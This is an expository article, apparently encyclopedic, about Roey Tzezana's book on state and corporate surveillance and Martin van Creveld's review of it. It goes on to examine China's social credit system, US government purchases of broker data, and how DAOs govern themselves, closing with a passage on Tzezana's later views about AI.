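# Roey Tzezana's "Rulers of the Future": technology and power among states, companies and individuals

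## The book, its author and its argument

*Rulers of the Future* is a book by the Israeli futurist Roey Tzezana about power in a society where machines record and analyse almost everything people do. It came out in Hebrew in Tel Aviv in 2017. Tzezana asks who gains from this. He fears that governments and large companies will work together to watch and steer everyone else, and he hopes that ordinary people, organized in their own networks, can use the same technology to resist them.

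The Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld sets out the book's argument in *From Bad to Worse, I Myself Would Say*, a review of roughly a thousand words. Nearly everything an English reader can learn about the book's contents comes from him. The review is undated, but he cites a magazine article of 21 October 2017, so he finished it after that. He mixes Tzezana's claims with his own examples and opinions, and much of the detail could come from either man. He does credit Tzezana by name with the question of who profits, the warning about states and companies joining forces, and the proposal for a citizens' organization that might preserve democracy.

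### From nanotechnology to futures research

Tzezana (רועי צזנה, sometimes spelled Tsezana or Cezana in English) earned a first degree in biology in 2005 and a doctorate in nanotechnology in 2011, both at the Technion in Haifa, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Roey Tzezana*. He then moved into futures research, the study of where technology and society may be heading, as a fellow of the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security at Tel Aviv University. His university profile describes his field as emerging and disruptive technologies and their impact on society. Van Creveld calls him a computer expert, which fits his training only loosely.

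Tzezana, who would later warn against states and corporations, worked with private companies, government ministries, the Israeli police and the European Union in his early research, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. He also taught courses about the future at the Hebrew University and the Technion, wrote a science blog called *Mada Acher* ("A Different Science"), and often spoke on Israeli television and radio. He is a graduate of Singularity University, a Californian teaching organization that the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil helped to found. Van Creveld compares Tzezana with Kurzweil.

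Tzezana crowdfunded his first book, *Guide to the Future* (המדריך לעתיד), which appeared towards the end of 2013. His Lifeboat Foundation biography calls it a bestseller, with three editions and translations under way. People usually write such biographies themselves, so "bestseller" is weak evidence without a sales figure, though three editions suggest a real readership.

The subtitle of that first book translates as "the technological revolutions that will change our lives", which presents the public as a single group affected by technology. Tzezana's title four years later, "Rulers of the Future", singles out those who hold power.

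### One book, two subtitles

The Hebrew title is השולטים בעתיד (*Ha-sholtim ba-atid*), literally "those who rule the future". Hebrew uses the same preposition for ruling over something and for being in a time, so the title can equally mean "those who rule in the future". The full Hebrew and English titles appear in the entry *Tzezana, Roey* in VIAF, an international file that combines libraries' records of authors' names.

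The Hebrew subtitle is הון-שלטון, טכנולוגיה, תקווה ("capital-government, technology, hope"). Israelis use the term *hon-shilton*, usually critically, for close ties between the wealthy and people in office. *Shilton* shares its root with *sholtim*, the "rulers" of the title, so Hebrew readers can hear the link between them. Tzezana uses the familiar term for his main worry, an alliance between business and the state. "Technology" refers to the means, and "hope" to the possible way out.

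English has no compound like *hon-shilton*, so the English subtitle, "Leviathans, sharks and the hope for change", splits it into leviathans for the state and sharks for business. The subtitle omits the word "technology" and keeps hope at the end. The English title in the library file probably comes from an English title page in the Hebrew book, which Israeli publishers often include, so it does not show that an English edition exists.

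Both versions begin with two powers that are already established and close to each other, and end with hope that is not attributed to anyone.

### From sensors to the question of who profits

In van Creveld's account, the argument starts with sensors becoming so small and cheap that people can put them wherever they want: on streets, in cars, on doors and windows, in single rooms, on barely noticeable drones, in gadgets and in clothing. They could also go inside the human body if the legal obstacles were removed. For the first time in history, he writes, it is possible to record everything that takes place anywhere.

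The next step is storage. Whoever holds such records can easily keep them forever, and can also alter them. Van Creveld gives alteration only half a sentence, but the point is fairly important. An official who can change the records has more power over people than one who can only read them, because people may be unable to prove that a record is wrong.

Artificial intelligence then makes the archive usable. Human clerks, however many, could not search a complete record of a country's daily life, and this once put a practical limit on how closely a government could watch its people. Software that finds patterns by itself removes much of that limit. Van Creveld's list of what it could search includes people's health, habits and movements, what they eat, wear, read and say, whom they know and how well, and every payment they make. He even includes what they find in the street and whether they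 return it to its owner, and he ends the list with their thoughts and emotions.

None of these steps determines who will benefit. A sensor that sends data about a patient's heart to a doctor could send the same data to an insurer or a police force. According to van Creveld's review, Tzezana raises his central question here, which van Creveld puts in Latin as *qui bono* (who profits?). Tzezana made the same point around the time of the book in a talk at the Bloomfield Science Museum in Jerusalem, which the Israeli popular science site Hayadan covered in *The fear is not about artificial intelligence*. He told his audience that for the coming decades they should fear the people who control AI rather than AI itself.

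### Leviathans, sharks and the Cloud

Tzezana answers his question with three figures.

The Leviathan is the state. The name comes from a sea monster in the Bible, and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes used it as the title of his 1651 book, in which people escape constant danger by submitting to one overwhelming sovereign power. In modern Hebrew, *livyatan* is also the everyday word for a whale, which may explain the choice of sharks as its companions. According to Van Creveld, rulers since the Egyptian pharaohs have gathered whatever information they could about their subjects to keep them in check and head off rebellion. A modern state with sensors, data links and AI would have the same motive and far better means, and he thinks tyranny is a possible result, and in many cases a likely one.

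The sharks are the business leaders who build the technology and use it to increase their own power and profits. They have influence, but they cannot make laws or imprison anyone. Van Creveld describes them using their data to identify and manipulate the thoughts, hopes, feelings and wishes of everybody who has ever used a mobile phone or computer.

Tzezana sees the real danger in cooperation between states and companies, which van Creveld reports him as calling close at hand. They already work together, and he fears they will do so much more closely, until they form a joint political and economic complex that leaves everyone else in servitude. Van Creveld does not explain why an alliance should be so much worse than either alone, but his descriptions of the two suggest a reason. States can compel people, companies can study and persuade them, and each is short of the other's power. Their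 rivalry also gives citizens some protection, since a government may restrain a company and a company may refuse a government's request for data. An alliance would remove that protection. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far states and companies share interests. Where they fight over data, taxes or regulation, the danger is smaller than the book implies.

Van Creveld gives China's Social Credit System, a set of state programmes for rewarding and punishing conduct, as an example of such a system. He takes the details from the magazine article and does not attribute them to Tzezana, so the example may well be his own. He also thinks that little apart from law keeps Western countries from building something similar, and that a worse threat of terrorism would lead them to abandon those laws. If he is right, citizens would need a defence that does not rely on legislators' goodwill.

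The third figure is the Cloud. In van Creveld's account, it is a network of ordinary members who share both the data and the rules for using it, and is unrelated to cloud computing. It would operate as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which runs on shared software and its members' votes and has no head office. The Cloud would collect as much information as the Chinese state and process it in similar ways, but every member could see the data and the rules by which the network classifies people.

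According to van Creveld, Tzezana accepts that sensors will record people and looks for safety in sharing the results as widely as possible. That answer could satisfy someone who objects to surveillance because it gives a few people power over the many, but not someone who simply wants to be left alone. Van Creveld dislikes the idea of everyone rating everyone else in public, and he thinks Tzezana's solution is worse than the problem.

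### Who gains first

In van Creveld's review, states and companies gain first, because they are already building the sensor networks and already hold the data. Power for citizens comes later and is only a hope, since van Creveld writes that Tzezana "hopes" the Cloud will thwart the sharks and Leviathans. The review therefore does not support reading the book as a celebration of technology that gives individuals and small groups great power.

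The two halves of the argument, the fear and the hope, therefore need different kinds of support. Pointing to what governments and companies are doing may be enough to show that the fear is reasonable. The hope requires a network that strangers would trust with intimate data and that could grow large enough to matter against a state, which barely existed in 2017. The hope is also collective. A person acting alone has almost no part in van Creveld's summary, except as someone under observation or as a member of the Cloud.

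### Reception

Little has been written about the book in English beyond van Creveld's review, and no sales figures or translated edition have been found. Van Creveld read it on the recommendation of his son Eldad, who works in computer networking education in Israel. He found its conclusions "not encouraging, to say the least", and he seems to have accepted almost all of Tzezana's account of the problem but disagreed with his proposed solution.

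Later biographies of Tzezana mention the book without describing it. *Dr. Roey Tzezana*, a profile from the Jio Institute, an Indian university, lists it with *Guide to the Future* as one of his two books. It also lists posts at the AI company SparkBeyond and at the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs large prize competitions for solving global problems. *Roey Tzezana, Ph.D*, from the longevity organization Lifespan.io, credits him with "several best-selling books" and adds that Israel's finance minister described one of them as a book every politician should read. The biography does not name that book. It may be *Rulers of the Future*, since the remark fits a book about government and capital better than a general guide to coming technologies, but this is only a guess.

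By 2026, journalists were introducing Tzezana through his work on AI. Weissberg (2026) presented him as a futures and AI researcher at Tel Aviv University in *האם המקצוע שלכם ישרוד את המהפכה?* ("Will your profession survive the revolution?"), a podcast from the business newspaper *Globes*. In October, Blizovsky (2026) also mentioned his newer post as co-founder and chief research director of the SHIELD.ai Institute, which works on AI safety, in *כשהבינה המלאכותית לומדת לעקוף את הכללים* ("When artificial intelligence learns to get around the rules").

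## State and company surveillance: China's credit scores and American data purchases

China's Social Credit System and the American government's purchases of personal data are two test cases for Tzezana's fear of an alliance between states and companies.

### How a record becomes a refusal

Surveillance restricts people only when an authority attaches a record to a named person, judges it, and passes the judgement to whoever controls a service that the person needs. The authority can do this with a score or a list.

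A score turns many kinds of conduct into one number. The operator matches records to a person, gives each kind of act a weight, and adds up the results. A bank, a railway or a school then sets a minimum score and automatically rejects anyone below it. If a lender requires 600 points, someone with 599 gets no loan and may never learn which act put them below the minimum. A score also extends penalties from one part of life to another, so a traffic offence can lead a bank to refuse someone a loan.

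A single event, such as an unpaid court judgment, is enough to put a person on a blacklist. Everyone who checks the list refuses the same services to all the people on it. The penalty can be harsh, but the person usually knows the reason for it and what would end it.

### The score from 350 to 950

Van Creveld describes a Chinese scoring system, which the government was to complete by 2020, that would automatically rate every citizen from 350 to 950 points. People would gain fractions of a point for dressing neatly or losing weight on a doctor's orders, and lose some for jaywalking. He suggests they would also lose some for raising their voice at an official or trying to open a foreign article about Tibet. The total would decide a person's access to credit, health services, schools, jobs and travel. Officials would set the point values, change them from time to time and keep many of the rules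 secret.

The details come from R. Botsman's October 2017 article in *Wired*, and the reviewer almost certainly added them. Tzezana could have used the article only if his book went to press in the last weeks of that year. His name also does not appear in this passage of the review. It next appears in the discussion of the Cloud, where the comparison with China's data collection may come from the book. Tzezana may therefore have discussed China, but there is no good reason to credit him with the 350-to-950 score.

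The range in fact belonged to Sesame Credit, a private product launched in 2015 by Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Users of Ant's payment app, Alipay, could choose to join, and a high score let them do things like rent items without a deposit. In the book's terms, Sesame Credit was the product of a "shark" (a company), but the review attributes it to the "Leviathan" (the state).

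Other writers made the same mistake. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, published a commentary by Tan Ming Hui and Walid Lemrini in February 2018 that also gives 350 to 950 as the range of the state's score. They list Ant Financial among eight private companies supporting the government's plan, and this connection probably helped people confuse the company's score with the state's.

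### What the Chinese state built

The Chinese state's own social credit system dates from a plan of June 2014. It has worked mostly through blacklists, records on companies and local trials. Some of the trials gave residents points, but no national score followed. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, started people at 1,000 points and deducted points for offences such as traffic violations.

Courts run the best-known blacklist. When someone ignores a court order to pay a debt or fine, the court adds their name to a public list of defaulters. People on the list cannot buy luxury travel, premium services or expensive goods until they pay, according to the consultancy ChoZan's *China's Social Credit System in 2025*. The state magazine Beijing Review reports that they also face limits on employment and financial services, and that the number of individuals on the list fell in 2024 for the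 first time in a decade. The state record does lead to refused services, and private businesses have to help enforce the restrictions. But people are listed for ignoring a court ruling, which doesn't require a computer to score their whole lives.

On 31 March 2025 the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued a guideline with 23 measures for improving the social credit system. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer (2025) calls it the first significant high-level general statement on the subject since 2014. China's State Council says the aim is a unified national market, with a credit system covering "all types of entities". That phrase could include individuals, but the emphasis is commercial. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) notes that the new rules still do not create a universal score for every person and company, and focus on whether businesses can trust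 each other in transactions.

Companies face the heaviest new penalties. Interesse writes in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that a business the authorities class as seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds and tax incentives, as well as the right to offer securities. Blacklists for particular industries, including real estate, energy and internet services, are also growing.

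The system is also less unified than van Creveld expected. In his account, government computers would make billions of automatic decisions a day. In April 2025, eleven years after the original plan, the state had still not combined its own records. Experts cited by China's State Council that month hoped the guideline would help with fragmented rules and "data silos", meaning records that offices keep separate.

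Since then the government has introduced clearer rules on "credit repair", the process by which companies apply to have negative records removed. The rules took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025). In June the tax authority said that more companies were repairing their records, according to China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026). *China Daily* is a state newspaper and has reason to present the system as a success. Still, its report concerns whether businesses pay their taxes and social security contributions, not ratings of citizens' clothes.

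China's surveillance is still extensive. The RSIS commentary mentions a surveillance programme called Sharp Eyes and a "Police Cloud" that helps the authorities monitor dissidents. The police do much of the political monitoring that the review attributes to a credit score. AI could bring police surveillance and the credit system closer together. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports on a Chinese legal scholar who thinks AI would greatly improve the government's ability to monitor and assess citizens, at the risk of creating large-scale surveillance. The scholar was still describing this as a risk in November 2026, six years after the date van Creveld gave for the system's completion.

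### How American agencies buy data

The US government can buy much of its information. The ODNI Senior Advisory Group (2022), a panel of outside advisers to the Director of National Intelligence, described this trade in a report that the government released in redacted form in June 2023.

The sellers are data brokers, companies that collect personal information and resell it. Their files can include credit histories, insurance claims, incomes, ethnicities and purchases, gathered from public records, shops' loyalty cards, warranty forms and web browsing, as well as locations from smartphones. Brokers may remove the names, but a buyer can often restore them by combining the file with other data on sale. For example, very few people could own a phone that is at one house every night and at one office every working day.

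The panel found that such data now covers nearly everyone. It is as sensitive as information that the government could once get only by targeting a particular person, if at all.

The law treats the same information differently depending on how an agency gets it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of one person's movements from a phone company. Yet brokers sell the same kind of record for millions of people, and intelligence agencies can buy it because they regard anything on open sale as publicly available. A 1986 law stops some companies from selling customers' data to the government but does not cover brokers, which barely existed then. Those companies can therefore sell to a broker, which can sell to an agency, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania explains.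 The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the agency needs only a procurement contract.

The agencies had lost track of what they were buying. The ODNI Senior Advisory Group recommended that all 18 members of the intelligence community catalogue their purchases, and noted that earlier attempts had failed. EPIC (2023), a privacy group that had requested the report's release, also pointed out that the agencies had no common position on what *Carpenter* meant for them. The state described here seems far from all-seeing, but its unrecorded purchases are still worrying because nobody can supervise them.

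The panel considered only data that anyone can buy. The official definition in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information* also includes information that companies voluntarily give the government for its exclusive use, either on request or on their own initiative. Such voluntary sharing comes closest to the alliance Tzezana fears.

### American practice in 2026

The intelligence agencies have adopted some rules of their own. A May 2024 framework set stricter rules for sensitive data and required agencies to review their purchases periodically, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024). A year later, The Intercept (2025) found contract documents for a single portal through which spy agencies could use purchased data. Brokers were selling more data than the agencies could handle, and the portal was meant to solve that problem.

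In September 2026 the office published its first report on the purchases, with figures on sensitive data and some of the spending. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that federal law enforcement has disclosed nothing comparable. Most of what is known about the FBI's purchases comes from its director, Kash Patel, who told senators in March that the bureau buys commercial data and had gained "valuable intelligence" from it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the purchases included location data from online advertising, and that Patel's predecessor had given Congress a different answer in 2023. Senator Ron Wyden said the practice violated the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, while Senator Tom Cotton defended it. In April another speaker in the Senate named the Pentagon and the immigration agencies ICE and CBP as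 buyers too, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

AI makes the purchased data more useful because it can search files too large for analysts to read. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. Companies would then supply both the data and the tools to analyse it.

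The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a proposal in Congress, would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers, according to Rep. Lofgren's office. The watchdog group POGO noted that the text House leaders put forward in the spring did not restrict these purchases. In November, more than 25 civil society groups were still asking Congress to act.

### Would terrorism sweep the laws away?

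The American purchases suggest that privacy laws do less than van Creveld thinks to keep Western countries from developing a system like China's. The laws did not cover data brokers, so agencies obtained data on millions of people without having to break or repeal them.

He also overlooks obstacles other than law, such as China's unconnected files. Another is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read it, so the messaging company has no readable messages to hand over. In October 2026, Signal answered a grand jury subpoena with only an account's creation time and last connection date, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. Encryption still leaves other records exposed, such as who has an account and when they use it.

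His prediction about terrorism has better support. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, and the RSIS commentary notes that the public generally approved. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) describes the sweeping changes that followed the commission's 2004 findings, including new ways for agencies to share information. Governments may also keep such powers for other uses. Volinz (2025), in *Authoritarian Surveillance*, draws on the philosopher Giorgio Agamben to argue that emergency measures have become routine in democracies, which now use them even against welfare fraud.

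Support for the Patriot Act fell sharply after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed mass surveillance in 2013, and two years later Congress tried to end the bulk collection of Americans' data. The campaign group Demand Progress (2026) says that government agencies have since continued dragnet surveillance in even finer detail by buying data from brokers.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a more recent example. It lets agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including messages to and from Americans. The FBI searches these communications for information about Americans without a warrant. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Internal approval rules, which Congress wrote into law in 2024, probably account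 for part of the fall.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, although a court's earlier approval lets collection continue until March 2027. Its supporters hope to renew it through the annual defence bill before a new Congress meets. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if they wait. Elections and public anger can therefore restore some limits after a scare, though slowly. Data purchases grew without a new attack, because the market changed and Congress left an old law unchanged.

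### Two halves of the danger

The American case supports Tzezana's warning about cooperation between states and companies, although the two sides need no common political plan, because brokers want revenue and agencies want information. Brokers' loyalty to the state is also limited, since the ODNI Senior Advisory Group points out that foreign governments can buy the same data. In China the state has much more power over companies, and its credit system both uses and punishes them. This is hardly an alliance of equals, but it gives citizens little reason to hope that companies might resist the government.

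Neither case shows the general servitude that the book predicts. China imposes penalties that affect daily life, but mainly for particular offences such as unpaid debts. The United States has intimate data on nearly everyone, but no general system for using it to deny people loans or train tickets. A government that combined American data with Chinese penalties would come much closer to what Tzezana fears.

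## Citizens' networks as a counterweight: the decentralized organization

Tzezana's answer to an alliance of states and companies is the Cloud, a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) that shares its data and rules with all its members. Van Creveld compares it to Uber and Airbnb without their headquarters. Those companies match strangers, store their ratings, set the terms and take a share of each payment. In a DAO, software and members' votes would do these jobs.

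Members would also get insurance, dispute resolution, document storage and support from one another, without a company in between. According to van Creveld, these services would be far faster and cheaper than today's, and in some ways more reliable. They would probably matter a lot for recruitment, since few people would hand over intimate data just to defend democracy, but many might for cheap insurance.

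The review does not explain how the Cloud would keep states and companies out. If anyone can join, a police officer or a data broker can join too and read everything. American intelligence agencies already treat data that is openly for sale as publicly available, so they would be unlikely to ignore a free source. If the Cloud screens applicants, whoever screens them gains much of the power that the design is supposed to spread.

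### How a DAO works

In 2013, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) as a virtual entity whose members can spend its funds and change its code, according to the *Internet Policy Review* article *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, that can also run programs.

The founders of a DAO write smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that hold the organization's money and carry out its rules. They also issue tokens, which people keep in digital wallets. A person usually joins by buying tokens or by earning them through work.

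A member can then propose something, such as a new fee or a payment. Token holders vote on it or let a delegate vote for them, and each token normally counts as one vote. If the proposal passes, the smart contract makes the change or sends the money automatically, so no treasurer can hold up the payment. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, point out that casting votes on the blockchain can be expensive because each vote incurs a transaction fee. Many DAOs therefore vote on a separate website and record only the result on the blockchain. This is cheaper, but members have to trust the website and whoever acts on the result.

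A blockchain helps with one danger in van Creveld's account, that whoever holds the records can alter them. An official who changed one copy would not change the copies on the other computers. But a blockchain does not check whether an entry is true, so if a faulty sensor reports that someone was speeding, the network will preserve the mistake.

### An invented insurance pool

Suppose a thousand members of the Cloud form an insurance DAO. Each pays 10 a month, so the pool starts with 10,000. Four members have burst pipes and claim 2,000 each. The members approve all four claims and the smart contract pays out 8,000, leaving 2,000. A fifth claim of the same size would empty the pool, and a sixth would have to wait for the next month's payments, even if the members approved it.

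Now suppose that each token carries one vote and that the DAO has issued 10,000 tokens. Twenty early members hold 255 each, or 5,100 in total. The other 980 members hold five each, or 4,900. The twenty have 51% of the votes, so 2% of the members can decide every claim, although everyone pays the same premium. They may even profit from refusing claims, if a larger pool of funds makes their tokens more valuable.

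Low turnout would concentrate power further. If only one in ten of the small holders votes, they cast 490 votes in total, and two of the large holders can outvote them with a combined 510.

Giving each person one vote would solve this, but most DAOs identify members only by their wallets, and one person can open many. Equal voting therefore requires a DAO to check who its members are, which ends their anonymity and needs a checker they all trust. People must pass an identity check before they can hold tokens in Nexus Mutual, a DAO that covers members against losses in cryptocurrency, according to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026).

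### The DAO of 2016

The most famous DAO was an investment fund called "The DAO". The team behind the German start-up Slock.it launched the fund in 2016 so that investors could decide together which crypto start-ups to fund. It raised more than $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*. About 11,000 people invested.

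On 17 June 2016 an attacker began draining the fund. *Blockchain* (2017) explains that mistakes in the fund's code let the attacker collect several refunds for the same investment. Investors watched in real time but could not stop the attacker, who took nearly four million ether, then worth about $50 million.

The program had done what its code allowed. The computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer said the attacker had "simply read the terms and conditions more closely than anyone else", as quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Renowned Futurists Merkle, Hanson on the Future of Government Using DAOs*. Some Ethereum users agreed that "code is law", meaning that people should accept any result the software permits, including a theft.

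Most of the community disagreed. They adopted a new version of Ethereum's software that changed the shared record and gave the investors their ether back. Those who refused kept using the old record, in which the attacker still had the ether, and their version became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

The result produced by the code therefore stood only until enough people found it intolerable. The Block describes the decision as evidence of Ethereum's "social layer", Buterin's term for the people who uphold the network and set its priorities. This is only partly reassuring for Tzezana's Cloud. Its members could repair a disaster, but a majority able to return stolen money could also rewrite the record of someone it disliked. Nor could changing the record make leaked medical files secret again.

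Hopes for DAOs as a form of government survived the attack. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle published a proposal for a "DAO Democracy" in 2016, a year before Tzezana's book. He thought it could be more stable than existing democracies and make better use of citizens' expertise. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Merkle drew on, welcomed the interest but worried that careless designs would fail and discredit the idea.

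DAOs have since been good at raising money quickly for a single purpose. ConstitutionDAO collected more than $40 million within days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution, and refunded its contributors when it lost. UkraineDAO raised millions for Ukraine during the war with Russia. *Pioneering organizations and Israel's digital reset*, by Alon and Perry, who both advocate DAOs, reports that there were more than 50,000 DAOs with over $17.5 billion in assets by mid-2025. The Cloud would be harder to sustain than these campaigns, because its members would have to keep governing it for years.

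### Who holds the votes

Pahari and colleagues studied 48 large DAOs on Ethereum that anyone could join. In 39 of them, the ten biggest token holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six of the DAOs required people to register before voting, and on average holders had registered only 21% of the eligible tokens.

Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each held more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. They also report an average turnout of about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. The invented insurance pool, where twenty people are needed to control a majority, is fairly democratic by these standards.

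Delegation was supposed to help by letting busy members give their votes to someone better informed. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, found that a single delegate controlled half of the delegated voting power in ENS, which provides readable names for Ethereum wallets. In Compound, a lending service, 13 delegates held more than half, and in Uniswap, an exchange, 16 did. A popular website for choosing delegates can rank them by voting power, which probably helps the largest delegates gain more votes. Nouns, an art-auction DAO, distributes its tokens more evenly, but nine holders could still control half of them.

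Some of the concentration comes from defences against fraud. An attacker can buy enough tokens to win a single vote, use it to take the DAO's money, and then sell the tokens. To prevent this, some DAOs let people vote only if they lock up their tokens, sometimes for years. In Pahari and colleagues' study, none of the DAOs with this rule had suffered such an attack. But many holders dislike long locks, so they give their tokens to an intermediary that locks them and casts the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in Curve, a large trading service.

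Companies can gain power in the same way. The crypto exchange Binance stores its customers' tokens in its own wallets, and it holds enough tokens of a DAO called Lido to decide any vote there, though it may never use them. The venture capital firm a16z is one of the leading delegates in Compound. In the book's terms, sharks can gain power over a citizens' network by buying or storing its votes, without having to defeat it.

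Whoever writes the ballot may also influence the vote. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that an option's position on the ballot is linked to how much voting power it receives.

Most of this evidence comes from financial projects, where it may seem natural for the largest investors to have the most votes. A citizens' network could give its members equal votes, so these studies do not prove that the Cloud would fail. They do suggest that it should not copy the usual DAO design and that low turnout would probably remain a problem even with equal votes.

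### DAOs and the law

The Cloud would also need a legal form to sign contracts, own property and protect its members from its debts. *Exploratory work on decentralized autonomous organizations* (2026), a review for the United Nations trade law commission (UNCITRAL), finds that no jurisdiction has created an entirely new kind of legal person for DAOs. The Marshall Islands and Wyoming let them register as a type of limited liability company, and the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah has a special form of association for them. In Switzerland, Estonia and the Cayman Islands, founders put a DAO inside an ordinary association, company or foundation. The management board of an Estonian company still legally represents it, regardless of what token holders decide on the blockchain.

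In 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill that would have recognized DAOs as limited liability companies, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services.

In Israel, a Finance Ministry report recommended a committee on DAOs, according to Pearl Cohen's *Israeli Ministry of Finance Calls for Comprehensive Regulation of Digital Assets*. CoinDesk (2023) reported that the government set up a team from the finance and justice ministries in July 2023. The team later decided that the local market was too small to justify a special law. Alon and Perry object that the market will stay small as long as the law is unclear. They warn that Israeli courts could treat a DAO as a general partnership, which would make every member personally liable for all its debts. If a court ordered the invented insurance pool to pay 50,000 when it had only 2,000 left, any member might have to pay the remaining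 48,000.

Israel has been slow to put crypto rules in place. In March 2025 the chair of a parliamentary subcommittee said almost none of a February 2023 government decision had taken effect, according to the Knesset's *מהפכת טכנולוגיית ה-Web3, הבלוקצ'יין ותעשיית הקריפטו* (2025) ("The revolution of Web3 technology, blockchain and the crypto industry"). Officials also have reasons to want more control. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and the Anti-Money Laundering Challenge* (2026), a lawyer at Israel's Justice Ministry proposes global rules against money laundering through DAOs.

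The Cloud would therefore have to either register and depend on a state for legal protection, or stay unregistered and expose its members to lawsuits.

### Everyone rated by everyone

Van Creveld's main objection would apply even to a Cloud with fair votes and good legal protection. He says everyone would be "publicly rated by everyone else on everything all the time", and that moving from state surveillance to the Cloud would be going "from bad to worse". Neighbours, colleagues and former partners could all see and judge a member's life, and they might care much more about the details than an official would.

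Balietti and colleagues have a related worry about blockchains. They think a world where everyone has to agree on one authoritative record could become dystopian, because it would leave no room for ambiguity or different views of the same events. A majority vote would offer little protection to someone whose way of life the majority disliked.

But "worse" is probably too strong. Neighbours cannot imprison anyone, and members could see the rules and challenge a bad rating, unlike people under the secret rules van Creveld describes in China. Much depends on whether members could leave, which would be hard if landlords and employers began to demand a Cloud rating.

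The American science fiction writer David Brin has made the best-known case for mutual transparency, the idea that citizens should be able to watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them. Brin (2010), in *On Surveillance and Privacy*, argues that laws against looking have never long stopped elites from doing so, and says that for a decade nobody has been able to give him a major counterexample. In his view, democracy, markets, science and the courts all work because people can check on one another. He therefore expects either a society in which only the elite can see everything or one in which everyone can. He admits that universal access might also go wrong, but is certain that restricting it to the elite would be a calamity.

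Brin thinks that openness is the only way to keep some privacy, presumably because people who can see who is watching them can object. His argument is strongest for officials and companies, whose decisions affect many people, and much weaker for publishing what an ordinary person eats or buys. His two possible futures also leave out a middle course, in which citizens inspect the powerful and the law protects private life. Legal limits can have some effect, since the FBI's warrantless searches for Americans' messages fell sharply between 2022 and 2025.

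Watching the powerful has worked in some cases. David Banks describes one in a 2011 post on Cyborgology, a blog about technology and society. When a video showed a New York police officer using chemical spray on Occupy Wall Street protesters, a police spokesman implied that someone had edited it selectively. Other protesters had filmed the incident from different angles, so they could answer his claim.

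Banks still thinks that the powerful have the advantage. A guard who sees a knife on a screen knows what to do and has the authority to do it, while citizens who film police violence can only publish the video and hope that someone acts. Institutions also have more money for surveillance. Citizens usually share their videos through services and networks owned by large companies, which could block them if they tried hard enough.

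A blockchain would remove some of that dependence, because no single company would own the Cloud's records. Members would still need phones, internet connections and probably an app to reach those records. A government could order the app stores to remove the app even if it could not alter the blockchain.

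## One person with powerful tools: Tzezana on AI since the book

In van Creveld's account of the book, ordinary people gain power only by joining a network. Since the book was published, Tzezana has said much more about what a single person can do with AI, and some of these statements are hard to reconcile with it.

### Superpowers and plumbing

In September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Tzezana gave a talk in New York called "The One Man Team". CTech's *You can be a super person with AI* (2022) quotes him telling a business conference that AI can give people "superpowers" if they have the curiosity to find the tools and the courage to use them. Otherwise, he said, you will "stay behind while your competitors pass you", because there is no longer any place for mediocrity. He was working for the AI company SparkBeyond at the time, so the advice also suited his employer's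 business.

He was describing an advantage over rivals, which lasts only while they lack it. If one consultant uses AI to write reports in half the time, she can take on twice as many clients. Once all her competitors do the same, clients will probably pay less for each report.

Tzezana has followed his own advice. According to Hayadan's *Forecasts*, he built an AI tool that imitates his research method, starting from a field and a target year. Hayadan's *Future research* mentions a war game in which he and his colleagues used an AI double of Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah. A few people could apparently do work that once needed a staff of analysts, although it is hard to know whether the real Nasrallah would have made the same decisions.

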